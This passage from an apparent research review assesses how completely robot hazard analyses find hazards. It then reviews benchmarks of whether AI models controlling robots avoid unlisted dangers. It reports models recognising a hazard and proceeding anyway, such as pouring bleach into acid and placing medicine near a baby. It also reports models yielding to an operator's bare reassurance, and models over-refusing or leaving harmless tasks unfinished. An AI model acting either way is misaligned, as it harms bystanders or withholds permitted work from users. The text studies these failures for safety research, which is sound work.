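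A learned system could still improve on a list by looking for missing information. When a robot cannot establish a safety-relevant fact, Tsai and colleagues want it to treat that fact as unknown instead of safe. If the pitcher hides part of the cord, the robot should look from another angle or ask the user before it touches the lamp. This requires the robot to recognise its own uncertainty, which CORE does not yet do for individual images. Its guarantee uses the model's average error rate, so it does not distinguish camera images that are hard for the model from those that are easy.

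## How many hazards a list misses

People who trust hazard lists and people who distrust them disagree partly about what share of real hazards a careful analysis misses. Nobody can measure that share directly, because that would require a complete list to compare against. Researchers have instead compared separate analyses of the same robot, and planted hazards in simulated workplaces to see whether a search finds them. A company with robots already at work can also use its incident records to estimate how often new hazards will turn up.

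### Two analyses of one robot

In the clearest comparison, already described for the MIRAS walker, the expert workshop found 6 of the 16 hazards that Guiochet eventually listed, so it missed at least 63%. The ten it missed were ordinary hazards, including the robot shutting down during use, a collision with somebody other than the patient, and a fall that sets off no alarm or a late one.

The later HAZOP-UML analysis had two main parts. Going through the conditions in the use cases gave 14 of the 16 hazards, and going through the messages between patient and robot gave 13. Eleven appeared in both. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Of the 13 hazards from the messages, 11 were already on the list from the conditions, which suggests that the first search had found about 11/13, or 85%, of everything there was to find. The total would then be

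14 × 13 / 11 = 16.5

The estimate of 16.5 hazards is almost exactly the number found. But it assumes that a hazard missed by the first search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. The two searches probably missed the same hazards, so 16.5 is better read as a minimum.

Comparisons of STPA with older methods give mixed results. In the Japanese spacecraft trial mentioned earlier, STPA found everything in the fault tree and more. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart look for software safety requirements. They used STPA, fault trees, or failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each part could fail and what would follow. STPA was the most effective and took the longest. However, a comparison led by Sulaman at Lund University found that FMEA and STPA gave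 similar results for the same forward collision avoidance system.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with an extended version for systems that contain machine learning. The extended version also covers development decisions and breaks the learned functions into finer steps. Ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards that the extended version did, but the extended version was more complex and took longer. As with the students, the extra time spent searching may explain some of the additional hazards.

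The results also depend on the analyst, as they did in the three HAZOP-UML projects. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) describes this as the main limitation of structured methods. The University of York's *1.1 Identifying hazards* adds that an analysis of a robot's main task can be quite different from one that includes the surrounding work. A hospital robot that delivers medicine safely to a ward may still cause trouble if nobody there knows it has arrived.

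### Hazards outside the robot's job

Several robot studies missed whole groups of hazards because the analysts never asked the question that would have led to them. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, describe this problem in their own work at Bristol Robotics Laboratory. In six sessions in 2011, they analysed a design for a robot waiter that takes an order, fetches the drink from a bar and serves it. They applied SHARD, a relative of HAZOP with guide words such as "omission", "early" and "late", to a sample of the robot's tasks.

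The guide-word analysis worked well for faults inside the robot, such as a gripper too weak to hold a cup. But the team could not judge how serious a fault was without knowing what the robot might run into. A robot that crosses the room too fast might knock over a chair or a child, and none of the guide words prompted the team to consider which would be there. Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded that coping with things unrelated to its job may be most of what an autonomous robot has to do. They also warned that a guide-word set that looks complete could mislead manufacturers into thinking their analysis is complete.

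The team excluded other hazards before the analysis began by assuming that every cup would have a lid, that all bottles and cups could be handled in the same way, and that hot drinks would need no special behaviour. These simplifications are reasonable for a design study, but the intended settings included a home, where the robot might well have to carry an open mug of tea.

Their remedy, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), starts with the place instead of the task. The analyst lists background features such as floors and lighting, then objects, then "agents", meaning machines, animals and people that move with a purpose. The analyst sorts the objects by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes. These categories cover every object, because every object has some shape, but the list can still omit a hazard such as a puddle if nobody thinks to include it under "surfaces".

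Dogramadzi and colleagues tried ESHA on three robots:

- A group of four applied it to the waiter for less than two hours. They identified numerous safety requirements, and clearly would have found more with more time.
- Another group applied it to a search-and-rescue robot, although nobody involved knew enough about rescue work to be confident in the result. One of their ideas for keeping the robot from falling over an edge was an explosive bolt, which would need a hazard analysis of its own.
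- A master's student applied it to a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student's list of surroundings includes spilled beads, fire sprinklers, guide dogs, people on stretchers and children playing with the robot.

The student brainstormed that list without surveying a care home and analysed only some of the entries. In the trials, ESHA led people to consider things that had not come up under SHARD, but nobody completed both analyses of the same robot and counted the hazards, so the trials don't show how many SHARD misses.

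Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, came closer to an independent check. One researcher analysed a two-armed robot that helps people put on jackets, gowns and shoes, and a second then looked for weaknesses in the results. The first researcher found 105 hazards from robot errors using SHARD combined with UML diagrams, and 41 from user errors using STPA. The two lists were meant to cover different things, so their overlap doesn't show how complete they are.

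The list of 146 entries still had gaps. It covered how a relative or pet might distract or injure the user, but not how the robot might injure the relative or pet. The methods might also not fully cover the timing of joint actions, and could miss effects that build up over months, such as a user becoming dependent on help given too often. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues suggest adding the guide word "periodically" to catch such effects, and having healthcare experts assess them.

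Published standards have had similar gaps. Ertle (2013), in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, identified "object interaction hazards", which arise when something the robot is handling interacts with something nearby, such as the tissue box on the lit burner. According to Ertle, neither the relevant standards nor the research of the time addressed these hazards, so an analyst who relied on those sources could have missed all of them.

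These gaps make it hard to give a meaningful percentage of hazards that a list misses. Leaving out pets, for example, could count as one missing hazard or forty, depending on the level of detail. The walker's 16 hazards and the dressing robot's 146 were also counted differently, so they do not show that the dressing robot is nine times as dangerous.

### Simulated people who try to get hurt

A computer can search for hazards without fatigue, and the search need not be limited to sensible human behaviour. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, put a simulated worker into a model of a robot cell and rewarded it for getting into danger. At each step the worker chose one of 36 combinations of walking and bending, and the program checked whether the worker's arms could reach the robot. They counted any contact as a hazard if the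 robot was moving fast enough to exceed ISO's force limits.

Each attempt had eight steps of 0.2 seconds, so the number of possible sequences was

36⁸ ≈ 2.8 trillion

The program could make at most 320 attempts per run, so it used a guided search, which returns more often to actions that have led to danger before. For comparison, the researchers also ran a search that chose actions at random. People who had not developed the method designed six workplaces, each with one deliberate flaw, and each search ran ten times in every workplace.

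| Planted flaw | Runs that missed it, guided | Runs that missed it, random | Average attempts, guided | Average attempts, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is within reach of an opening in the barrier | 0 | 0 | 16.3 | 37.4 |
| A pressure-sensitive mat does not cover the sides of the cell | 1 | 4 | 131.6 | 203.4 |
| The robot is slow enough to hit an arm but not a head | 0 | 1 | 83.1 | 115.8 |
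| The robot passes too close to a light curtain to stop in time | 0 | 0 | 14.9 | 28.5 |
| Two scanners each stop only one of two robots | 0 | 2 | 69.4 | 174.3 |
| The speed limit ignores the weight of the load | 0 | 0 | 24.6 | 71.1 |

The guided search missed the flaw in 1 of 60 runs and the random search in 7 of 60. That difference could partly be luck, but the guided search was also faster in all six workplaces. In its one miss, it kept returning to a milder collision, in which the worker walked around the mat and reached behind the fence, and never found the more forceful one nearby.

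These results are impressive, since a busy engineer could easily overlook such flaws. But the low miss rate applies only to planted flaws, not to hazards in general. The definition of a hazard covers only contact with the robot, which leaves out harms such as falling bins and scalds, and the researchers excluded random component failures. A person also has to replay each dangerous sequence and decide whether it could happen.

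Huck and colleagues describe a trade-off between detail and exhaustiveness. A detailed simulation can include the shape of a fence and the time an arm takes to stop, but it has too many possible sequences to try them all. A program may be able to check every sequence in a simpler, formal model, but the simplification can leave out the hazard. For example, a model that records only whether the worker is "inside" or "outside" the cell cannot represent someone standing outside and reaching in.

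They hoped researchers would eventually combine the two. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) proposes a method that combines a formal layer with a simulation layer. It addresses a weakness of many earlier model-checking tools, which return only one example of how the system could become unsafe, so an analyst has to run them repeatedly. Combining the layers can reduce the trade-off, but both still contain only what somebody put into them.

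### The chance that the next incident is new

Once robots are at work, their incident records contain some information about incidents that have not happened yet. The Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds of incident that have occurred exactly once. If n₁ is that number and N is the total number of incidents, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about

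n₁ / N

If we removed one incident from the records, its kind would still be on the list unless that incident was the only one of its kind. The share of incidents that would have looked new if removed this way is n₁/N, so the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is roughly the same.

Suppose two companies have each recorded 2,000 incidents, including near misses. The figures are invented:

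| | Warehouse robots | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents recorded | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Kinds of incident | 25 | 310 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 2 | 120 |
| Chance that the next incident is of a new kind | 0.1% | 6% |

The household company should expect about six of its next 100 incidents to be of kinds missing from its list, and the warehouse company about one of its next 1,000. Both companies have the same number of incidents, so the difference comes entirely from how varied the incidents are.

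The estimate assumes that future incidents will come from the same mixture of circumstances as past ones, which stops being true when the company adds a task or enters a new country. It also doesn't measure severity, so the one new incident in a thousand could be a death. It covers only incidents that somebody connects with the robot. If a child swallows medicine hours after the robot left it within reach, the family may never report it as a robot incident.

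The estimate also depends on how a "kind" is defined. If the household company merged its 310 kinds into ten broad ones, such as "robot hits object", hardly any would have occurred only once, and the estimate would fall to almost zero without the robots being any safer. A company that wants to use the estimate honestly has to set its categories before it looks at the result.

The same calculation works for a hazard analysis. In the tables for the MIRAS walker, the analyst connected deviations to hazards 525 times, and only one hazard, the disturbance of medical staff, came up just once. Another connection made the same way from the same diagrams would therefore have had an estimated 1/525 chance, or about 0.2%, of leading to a new hazard. This is a good reason to stop working on those diagrams, even if they left some hazards out.

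### What hours without harm can show

Companies often cite the hours their robots have worked without hurting anyone. If harm occurs at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−rN). A statistician who wants 95% confidence looks for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / N ≈ 3 / N

With 65,000 harm-free hours, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at 3/65,000, or about one harm per 21,700 hours. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone cannot show that.

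At the upper bound of one harm per 21,700 hours, the 150 robots in an earlier example, which together run 1.1 million hours a year, would hurt about 50 people a year. To lower the bound to one harm per million hours, the company would need three million hours without an injury, which would take this fleet almost three years.

Agility Robotics reports the 65,000 hours for Digit, which worked behind barriers, so even if nobody was hurt in that time, the bound applies only to robots that work that way. A robot can strike somebody only if it makes a dangerous movement while a person is within reach. The barrier makes it very rare for a person to be within reach, so the record is weak evidence of how often the robot moves dangerously.

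Suppose the robot falls or swings an arm dangerously once every 500 hours. In 65,000 hours it would do so 130 times, and if it worked behind a barrier, it might well hurt nobody. In a shared aisle where a person was within reach 5% of the time, the same 130 movements would hit six or seven people. The two safety records would differ even though the robot behaved the same way.

The hours a robot works behind a barrier are more useful if the company records dangerous movements as well as injuries. An engineer could use a log of every fall, dropped bin and late stop to estimate what might have happened with people nearby. The log would still miss hazards that people create by being there, such as a worker leaning on the robot or stepping backwards into its path. Earlier hours are also a weaker guide to future risk after a major software update or a change to a new model such as Digit 5.

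### How a safety case argues that its list is complete

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems, in work sponsored by Dstl, the British defence laboratory. An engineer starts with a broad claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

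Their template includes claims that the hazard analysis identifies all relevant scenarios, that it used adequate criteria for judging risk, that its process was appropriate and that the people involved had suitable qualifications and experience. For the warehouse robot, the evidence might include the completed HAZOP-UML tables, the analysts' training records, notes from a visit to the aisle and a report by a second team.

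The engineer also has to look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. If a reviewer points out that solvent could leak from a bin, a hazard that the list omits, then the list is incomplete. The engineer could add the hazard and check for similar ones. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. If the analysts never watched the night shift, their list may still be complete, but there is less reason to believe that it is. The engineer could send somebody to watch that shift.

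Reviewers continue until they judge the remaining doubts insignificant. Bloomfield and colleagues say that how to combine doubts into a level of confidence is still a research topic, and that the result will often be a qualitative judgment such as "adequate". Two competent reviewers could reasonably disagree about that judgment.

According to Dogramadzi and colleagues, the engineer cannot offer a formal proof instead because neither the robot's working life nor its environment has definite bounds. Analysts can aim to cover every logical type of hazard, but have to rely on knowledge and intuition for particular cases. In *Towards an ontological framework for environmental survey hazard analysis of autonomous systems*, Caleb-Solly and Harper (2021) acknowledge that early versions of ESHA used informal models and so gave only weak support to a safety argument. They are developing a formal framework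 as a stronger basis for claims of completeness. It could help a reviewer check that no category is missing, but people would still have to identify particular hazards, such as the puddle.

A claim that a hazard list is complete is therefore a claim about how well people searched for hazards. Good evidence for it would be the overlap between the hazards two independent teams find, the share of planted hazards that the search finds, and the share of incidents involving hazards not on the list.

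### Fixed and open settings

In a fixed setting, the evidence suggests that an informal workshop can miss more than half of the hazards that a systematic analysis would find. It also suggests that further work on the same robot would find most of the missed hazards and eventually stop producing new ones. To find them, the company can pay for a second team, run a simulated worker through the actual layout and track new kinds of incident. How many hazards all of these searches would miss is still unknown. None of the robot studies above followed a robot into service and compared the hazards listed for it with the accidents that happened.

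Dogramadzi and colleagues think ESHA can support a claim that designers have taken all reasonably foreseeable steps to identify hazards, but only for fairly simple robots with a few tasks in predictable places. With more tasks and places, they expect finding every interaction by hand to become prohibitively expensive, so more sophisticated robots would have to identify new hazards themselves while they work. Ertle also expected a robot's safety knowledge to remain incomplete, and tested ways for the robot to learn more from experience and demonstrations.

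Nobody has a credible figure for the share of hazards in homes that a list misses, and a figure from one home might not apply to another. The best available substitute is probably the rate at which new kinds of incident appear. In a warehouse, that rate should fall towards zero and stay there until the company changes the work. In homes, it may level off well above zero because families keep buying new things and their children grow.

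## Whether learned constraints hold in situations nobody listed

If new kinds of incident keep appearing in homes, a robot there has to recognise some dangers that no designer wrote down. Researchers cannot test this directly, because choosing a hazard to test means listing it. Instead, they usually put a model in charge of a robot, give it an ordinary instruction in a dangerous scene without any rule about the danger, and record whether it holds back.

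### Judging a danger and acting on it

LBJ-Bench, a set of household scenes by Chang and colleagues, has 91 hazardous scenes and 12 safe ones with similar tasks, such as closing a microwave when nothing is in the door's path. The hazardous tasks cannot be completed safely, so the right response is to refuse. After each step, a program checks the simulator for the dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner, and records harm if it occurs. The simulator does not model fire, so "harm" means that the robot created the danger. Three people watched recordings of 100 episodes, and their majority verdict matched the program's result in 98.

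The researchers tested twelve vision-language models in two ways. In the first test, the model received the scene and the instruction and answered yes or no to whether following the instruction would pose a safety risk. In the second, it controlled the robot and could use a command to refuse. Ten of the twelve answered yes for more than 87% of the hazardous instructions in the first test, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes in the second. The table shows seven of the models.

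| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% | 77.8% |
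| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

The last column is needed to interpret the others. Qwen3-VL-235B caused almost no harm, but mostly because it lacked the skill to do so, as it completed only 8.3% of the safe tasks. Across all twelve models, agents refused in 27.3% of hazardous episodes, failed in 35.3% and caused harm in 37.4%.

The scores for judging risk are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers asked the yes-or-no question only about hazardous instructions. A model that called everything risky would have scored 100%.

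Some of the reworded instructions made the harm less obvious or gave the request an innocent reason. Rewording made little difference overall, with harm rates of 34.9% to 40.5% across the versions, compared with 37.5% for the original instructions. Most of the danger came from the scene, so a user could get a harmful result without tricking the robot.

### Which dangers the models missed

How much the instruction revealed made a larger difference, and so did the type of hazard. These figures also combine all twelve models:

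| Group of scenes | Refused | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| Only the image shows the harm | 18.2% | 49.7% |
| The words hint at it, but it depends on something in the image | 28.5% | 34.4% |
| The words alone show it | 37.4% | 25.2% |
| Electrical | 54.7% | 8.6% |
| Fire | 27.3% | 28.3% |
| Contact with something hot | 41.3% | 29.5% |
| Collisions and falling objects | 32.7% | 29.8% |
| Damage to property | 18.9% | 43.6% |
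| Poisoning | 6.7% | 61.1% |

In the poisoning scenes, the robot was instructed to put a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. Nothing bad happens while the robot is moving. GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in the scenes with hot objects but caused harm in 94.7% of the poisoning episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 caused no harm in the scenes with hot objects, collisions or electricity, but caused harm in 74.7% of the poisoning episodes. Electrical harm was low partly because the agents rarely managed to get a tool into a socket.

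The models did worst on hazards that no force limit prevents, which counts against the hope that learned constraints will cover what physical limits can't.

### Vision-language-action models before and after training

Chang and colleagues also tested eight vision-language-action models, which output only movements. Seven never held still in response to a hazardous instruction. The eighth held still in 4.4% of episodes, but it completed none of the safe tasks.

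The researchers then fine-tuned three of the VLAs on 540 demonstrations of similar tasks. People and pets appeared in these demonstrations only with harmless objects, so the training covered the movements but included no hazards.

| Model | Safe tasks completed, before | Safe tasks completed, after | Harm, before | Harm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 16.7% | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| π₀ | 0% | 33.3% | 2.0% | 13.8% |
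| π₀.₅ | 19.4% | 38.9% | 19.0% | 34.6% |

All three became more useful and more dangerous. A low harm rate is therefore weak evidence of safety when a VLA cannot yet do the job. *RedVLA* (2026), which describes deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe behaviour in six VLAs, reports that 36% to 64% of runs both completed the task and broke the safety condition. Measuring only task success would have missed these violations.

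### Injury reports and weight limits

Hospital records are a less selective source of hazards than safety standards, because nobody had to predict the accidents in them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used reports from about 100 US emergency departments to build ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the benchmark used to test robot constitutions. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill in his mouth from a grandmother's pill case. Generative models turned the reports into 319 written scenes and 287 short videos, and human raters supplied the correct answers.

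The best models of September 2025 picked the most likely injury in the written scenes 92.3% of the time on average. The top models scored only 74% when predicting whether an action would increase or reduce the chance of injury. The models also did worse on video, where their accuracy at recognising risks was lower than in text by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1.

A third part of the benchmark tests written constraints. The model receives a rule about the robot's body and has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. One such rule says that each arm can carry 10 kilograms and that the robot must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms. Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of the 164 cases. They had the most trouble with rules about the gripper, such as not lifting something that would immediately rotate out of the gripper.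 The rule was explicit each time, but the model had to judge weight, balance or temperature from a picture.

Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 more examples of this kind, with reasoning that marked each object in turn as allowed or forbidden. The trained model broke fewer rules than any of the major models.

Newer models have surpassed the 2025 scores on constraints. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new robot-reasoning model does better than its predecessor and other leading models at following physical constraints and detecting people nearby. The 2025 scores on injuries and video are also a poor guide to what the best models can do now, because developers have since replaced the models tested. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests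 whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

Better recognition would not necessarily fix the problem in LBJ-Bench, where most models already recognised the hazards when asked.

### Why a model can know about a hazard and act anyway

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured in which settings models can recognize a hazard but fail to act on it. Six models received the same eleven laboratory and household tasks in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. In one task, somebody asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The information that revealed the hazard was available in every setting. If a model declined, a scripted operator urged it up to three times to go ahead, without mentioning the danger.

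Models carried out 14% of the dangerous tasks in chat and 47% in the simulator. The increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. Telling the model that it was the robot, instead of asking it to advise one, made no measurable difference by itself.

Models also refuse harmful requests less often when controlling a real robot than when answering in text. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven models on five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text and 19% when they controlled a simulated robot by commanding the position of its gripper. Six of the models controlled a real robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials.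 The similar rates give some reassurance about the other tests, which were run only in simulation.

A lack of information can't explain all of this. When the prompt included a list of the objects, models refused the task with the can on the burner in 51 of 70 samples if they were describing a plan in text, but never if they were controlling the simulated arm.

This is probably partly because "is this risky?" prompts a model to look for danger, while "close the microwave" does not. In 48.7% of the harmful episodes in LBJ-Bench, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the agents that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut harm from 37.4% to 30.4%, although the reminder contained no safety rule. Making them write brief reasoning before they acted did not help. Harm was 41.0% with the reasoning and 39.5% without it.

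Models also tend to check for danger only once, at the start of a task. In LBJ-Bench, 88% of safety refusals came before the arm had moved. Sun and colleagues found that only 12 of 214 safety refusals on the real robot came mid-task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first camera image. A model could easily miss a hazard that develops halfway through, like the lamp cord tightening around the pitcher.

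Sometimes the model identifies the danger but takes the wrong precaution. Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guards against a collision but not poisoning. When a cat was in the path of a microwave door, GPT-6 Astra planned to keep clear of the cat but still hit it.

In other cases the model treats the instruction as permission. Alt found that models flagged the hazard before acting in 55% of the unsafe episodes in which they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that pouring bleach into acid would release chlorine gas, poured it, and reported, "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out." Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 such episodes, but gave in to the operator in another 54. Models that gave in usually did so after the first reassurance, which contained no evidence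 that the operator understood the danger. The two GPT models never gave in during 1,131 episodes.

Alt suggests that developers' safety training covers conversations much better than robot control, and that the closed models may have had more training on other kinds of action. This fits the eleven tasks but not all of the evidence. GPT-6 Luna is also a closed model, and in LBJ-Bench it judged 95.6% of the instructions risky but caused harm in 63.4% of episodes.

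Vision-language-action models may lose some of their knowledge about harm when they are trained to control robots. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports that this training makes a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless instructions less distinct.

If models judge danger better when asked about it, a developer can have one copy of the model assess each instruction and let a second copy control the robot only if the first judges the instruction safe. SafeGate, the command-checking system described earlier, uses a more elaborate version of this check. In LBJ-Bench, GPT-6 Luna called 4.4% of the hazardous instructions safe, so if its answers stayed the same, the check would reduce its harm rate from 63.4% to at most 4.4%. Chang and colleagues did not test this combination, and their data cannot show how many harmless tasks it would block.

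### Refusing too much

Other tests suggest that it could block a lot of them. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,632 tasks, some with a single image and some with a sequence. The model could go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure or call a person. To get full marks, it had to choose the right response, identify any risk and propose a workable next step.

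The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, managed this in 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences. It also questioned or refused 49.2% of the single-image tasks that it could safely have carried out as asked, which is too often for a household robot. GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.7%.

Even models that identified the danger sometimes failed to choose an adequate precaution. GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the sequences where it correctly decided to proceed with precautions and correctly named the risk.

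Alt also paired each task with a harmless version, using sterile liquid in place of a bacterial culture, or a wooden spoon in place of a knife. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot step by step, it carried out few of the dangerous tasks but left 28% of the harmless ones unfinished. Failed movements explain some of this, since they preceded over a third of the unfinished tasks across all models. Still, every model either did something unsafe in at least a quarter of the hazardous episodes or left at least a fifth of the harmless tasks unfinished.

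Ten of the tasks had another version with a safe way to do the job, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife. Models took the safe route in 55% of episodes when they gave a single answer, but in only 29% when they controlled the robot step by step. The GPT models refused 84% of the time under step-by-step control. Refusing is easier to learn than finding a safe route, and a robot that has learned only to refuse will be safe mainly because it does little.

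Safety training can make a model restrict more safe tasks even as its overall score improves. Cui and colleagues trained a small open model on 40,000 examples, and its share of fully correct answers on the sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%. It stopped going ahead in cases that needed an intervention. But the share of safe tasks it restricted rose from 47.4% to 71.9%, and it called for a person in 55.6% of the cases it could have handled itself, up from 7.1%.

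### What a test built from a list can show

Chang and colleagues built LBJ-Bench from 17 types of hazard they had selected from safety standards and insurance surveys. They then paired sources of danger with things at risk, such as a hot pan with a hand, a baby, a kitten and a puppy. An engineer writing rules by hand might have started from the same documents, so it is fair to ask how its results can be evidence about hazards that nobody listed.

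It can say something, because the list belongs to the researchers and the robot never receives it. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) gives a useful way to describe what the model has to work out. Let I be the instruction, K the model's knowledge of the world and O what it observes. The function h equals 1 if the information in brackets is enough to conclude that carrying out the instruction is unsafe, and 0 if it isn't. A hazard is explicit in the instruction if

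h(I, K) = 1

and depends on the scene if

h(I, K) = 0 and h(I, K, O) = 1

Turning on a switch is harmless in most rooms, but the switch might power a soldering iron resting on a wooden desk. According to the paper, existing safety tests for robots consist almost entirely of tasks whose instructions make the harm explicit, so they differ little from tests in text. In Alt's tasks and some LBJ-Bench scenes, only the image shows the harm. A test with images may still depend on them less than it seems to. In EmbodiSafety, GPT-5.6 Sol got 50.3% of the single-image tasks fully right with the image and 32.3% from the words alone.

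An unlisted hazard may belong to neither group. The cleaning tablet imagined earlier gives off a poisonous gas in orange juice, so putting it there is dangerous, but h(I, K, O) = 0. At best, the robot can detect that it cannot identify the tablet and ask what it is.

LBJ-Bench tests only hazards that people recognise at once. Three annotators judged all 376 combinations of scene and instruction, and agreed every time on whether the instruction was harmful. Most of the hazards also come from published safety guidance, which may have been in the models' training data. Hazards that engineers overlook are probably harder, so a high score would be little evidence that a robot can avoid them. A low score is more informative, because if a robot leaves medicine beside a baby, a well-known household danger, there is no reason to expect it to do better with an obscure one.

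A model that does well on one list of hazards can also do badly on another. GPT-6 Astra carried out at most 10% of the dangerous tasks in each of Alt's settings, but caused harm in 39.2% of the episodes in LBJ-Bench. About two thirds of that harm came from the poisoning scenes. The tests differ in other ways too, such as the commands the model can use, but a manufacturer that had run only the first test would have greatly overestimated the model's safety.

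The most direct evidence would come from teaching a robot about some hazards and testing it on others. LBJ-Bench includes a rough version of this test, using a π₀.₅ model that other researchers had trained for safety on their own scenes. This model caused harm in 20.9% of episodes, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary version. It did better on fire and hot objects but much worse on collisions. The two versions had learned different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, but there is no sign of a general benefit.

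The training experiments by Jindal and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues do not settle the question either, because both used training examples similar to those in the test. A better experiment would leave a whole type of hazard out of training. For example, a robot could be trained on hazards involving collisions, electricity and fire, then tested on poisoning. If it also improved on poisoning, without refusing harmless tasks more often, it would have learned something more general than a list of hazards.

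### Written and learned constraints compared

When a robot with written constraints fails, an engineer can see which constraint it broke. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), for example, reports how often each VLA it tests violates each explicit safety specification. Learned constraints rarely allow this. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a small model trained to screen a robot's actions. When it passed an action as safe, it was right 92.1% of the time, but its accuracy in identifying the hazard was only 23.4%, so an engineer could not rely on its explanations to find out what it had learned.

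Written constraints still depend on perception. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a planner cannot enforce a constraint about a hazard that perception missed or attached to the wrong object.

| | Written constraints | Learned constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Good if the author knows the site and poor otherwise, as in the CORE trials. | Wider, but uneven. Agents in LBJ-Bench had no hazard rules and refused 54.7% of electrical episodes but 6.7% of poisoning ones. |
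| Predictability | High. An engineer can prove in advance how some rules will behave, as Rashid did. | Low. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every harmful request in text and none on the real robot, as Sun and colleagues found. |
| Checkability | An engineer can count violations of each rule, as in *SafeVLA-Bench*. | An engineer can measure error rates, but the reasons are unreliable. The guard in *EMBGuard* identified the hazard correctly 23.4% of the time. |
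| Ease of correction | An engineer can edit one rule. HAZOP-UML tables show which entries to review after a change. | Sometimes cheap, as with the 200 examples used by Jindal and colleagues, but other behaviour can change. Training by Cui and colleagues raised needless calls for a person from 7.1% to 55.6%. |
| Over-caution | A rule that cannot tell cases apart has to assume the worst. An arm that must use the speed limit for the face may move over ten times more slowly than necessary. | Common in careful models. GPT-6 Astra left 28% of harmless tasks unfinished in the step-by-step tests by Alt. |
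| How it fails | The robot carries on because nobody wrote a rule, or because perception missed the hazard. | The robot may recognise the hazard and carry on. This happened in 55% of the unsafe step-by-step episodes in the tests by Alt. |

Written constraints do better in most rows, but the first row is why people want learned ones. Learned constraints add little where a simple sensor is enough. Google's robot models can detect people who enter their working area and are designed to stop. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so an engineer who needs a guarantee would still install a scanner.

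No such sensor exists for medicine or peanuts, and the results for poisoning are far too poor to leave a robot to its own judgment. A designer could combine the two kinds of constraint by writing a crude rule and using the model only to recognise when it applies. The rule might stop the robot from moving medicine or cleaning products unless an adult confirms where they should go. The model would then only have to recognise a medicine bottle, not predict that a baby might open it an hour later. Recognition seems to be easier, since agents in LBJ-Bench misidentified the victim or the hazard in only 8.7% of harmful episodes. The rule would be a nuisance to a family that wanted the robot to tidy the bathroom, and it would cover only the products somebody thought to include.

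Alt also argues that an override should include an explicit acknowledgment of the specific hazard, and that developers need rules about who may give one. A person would have to say something like "yes, put the tablets on the low shelf, there are no children here" rather than "it's fine, go ahead."

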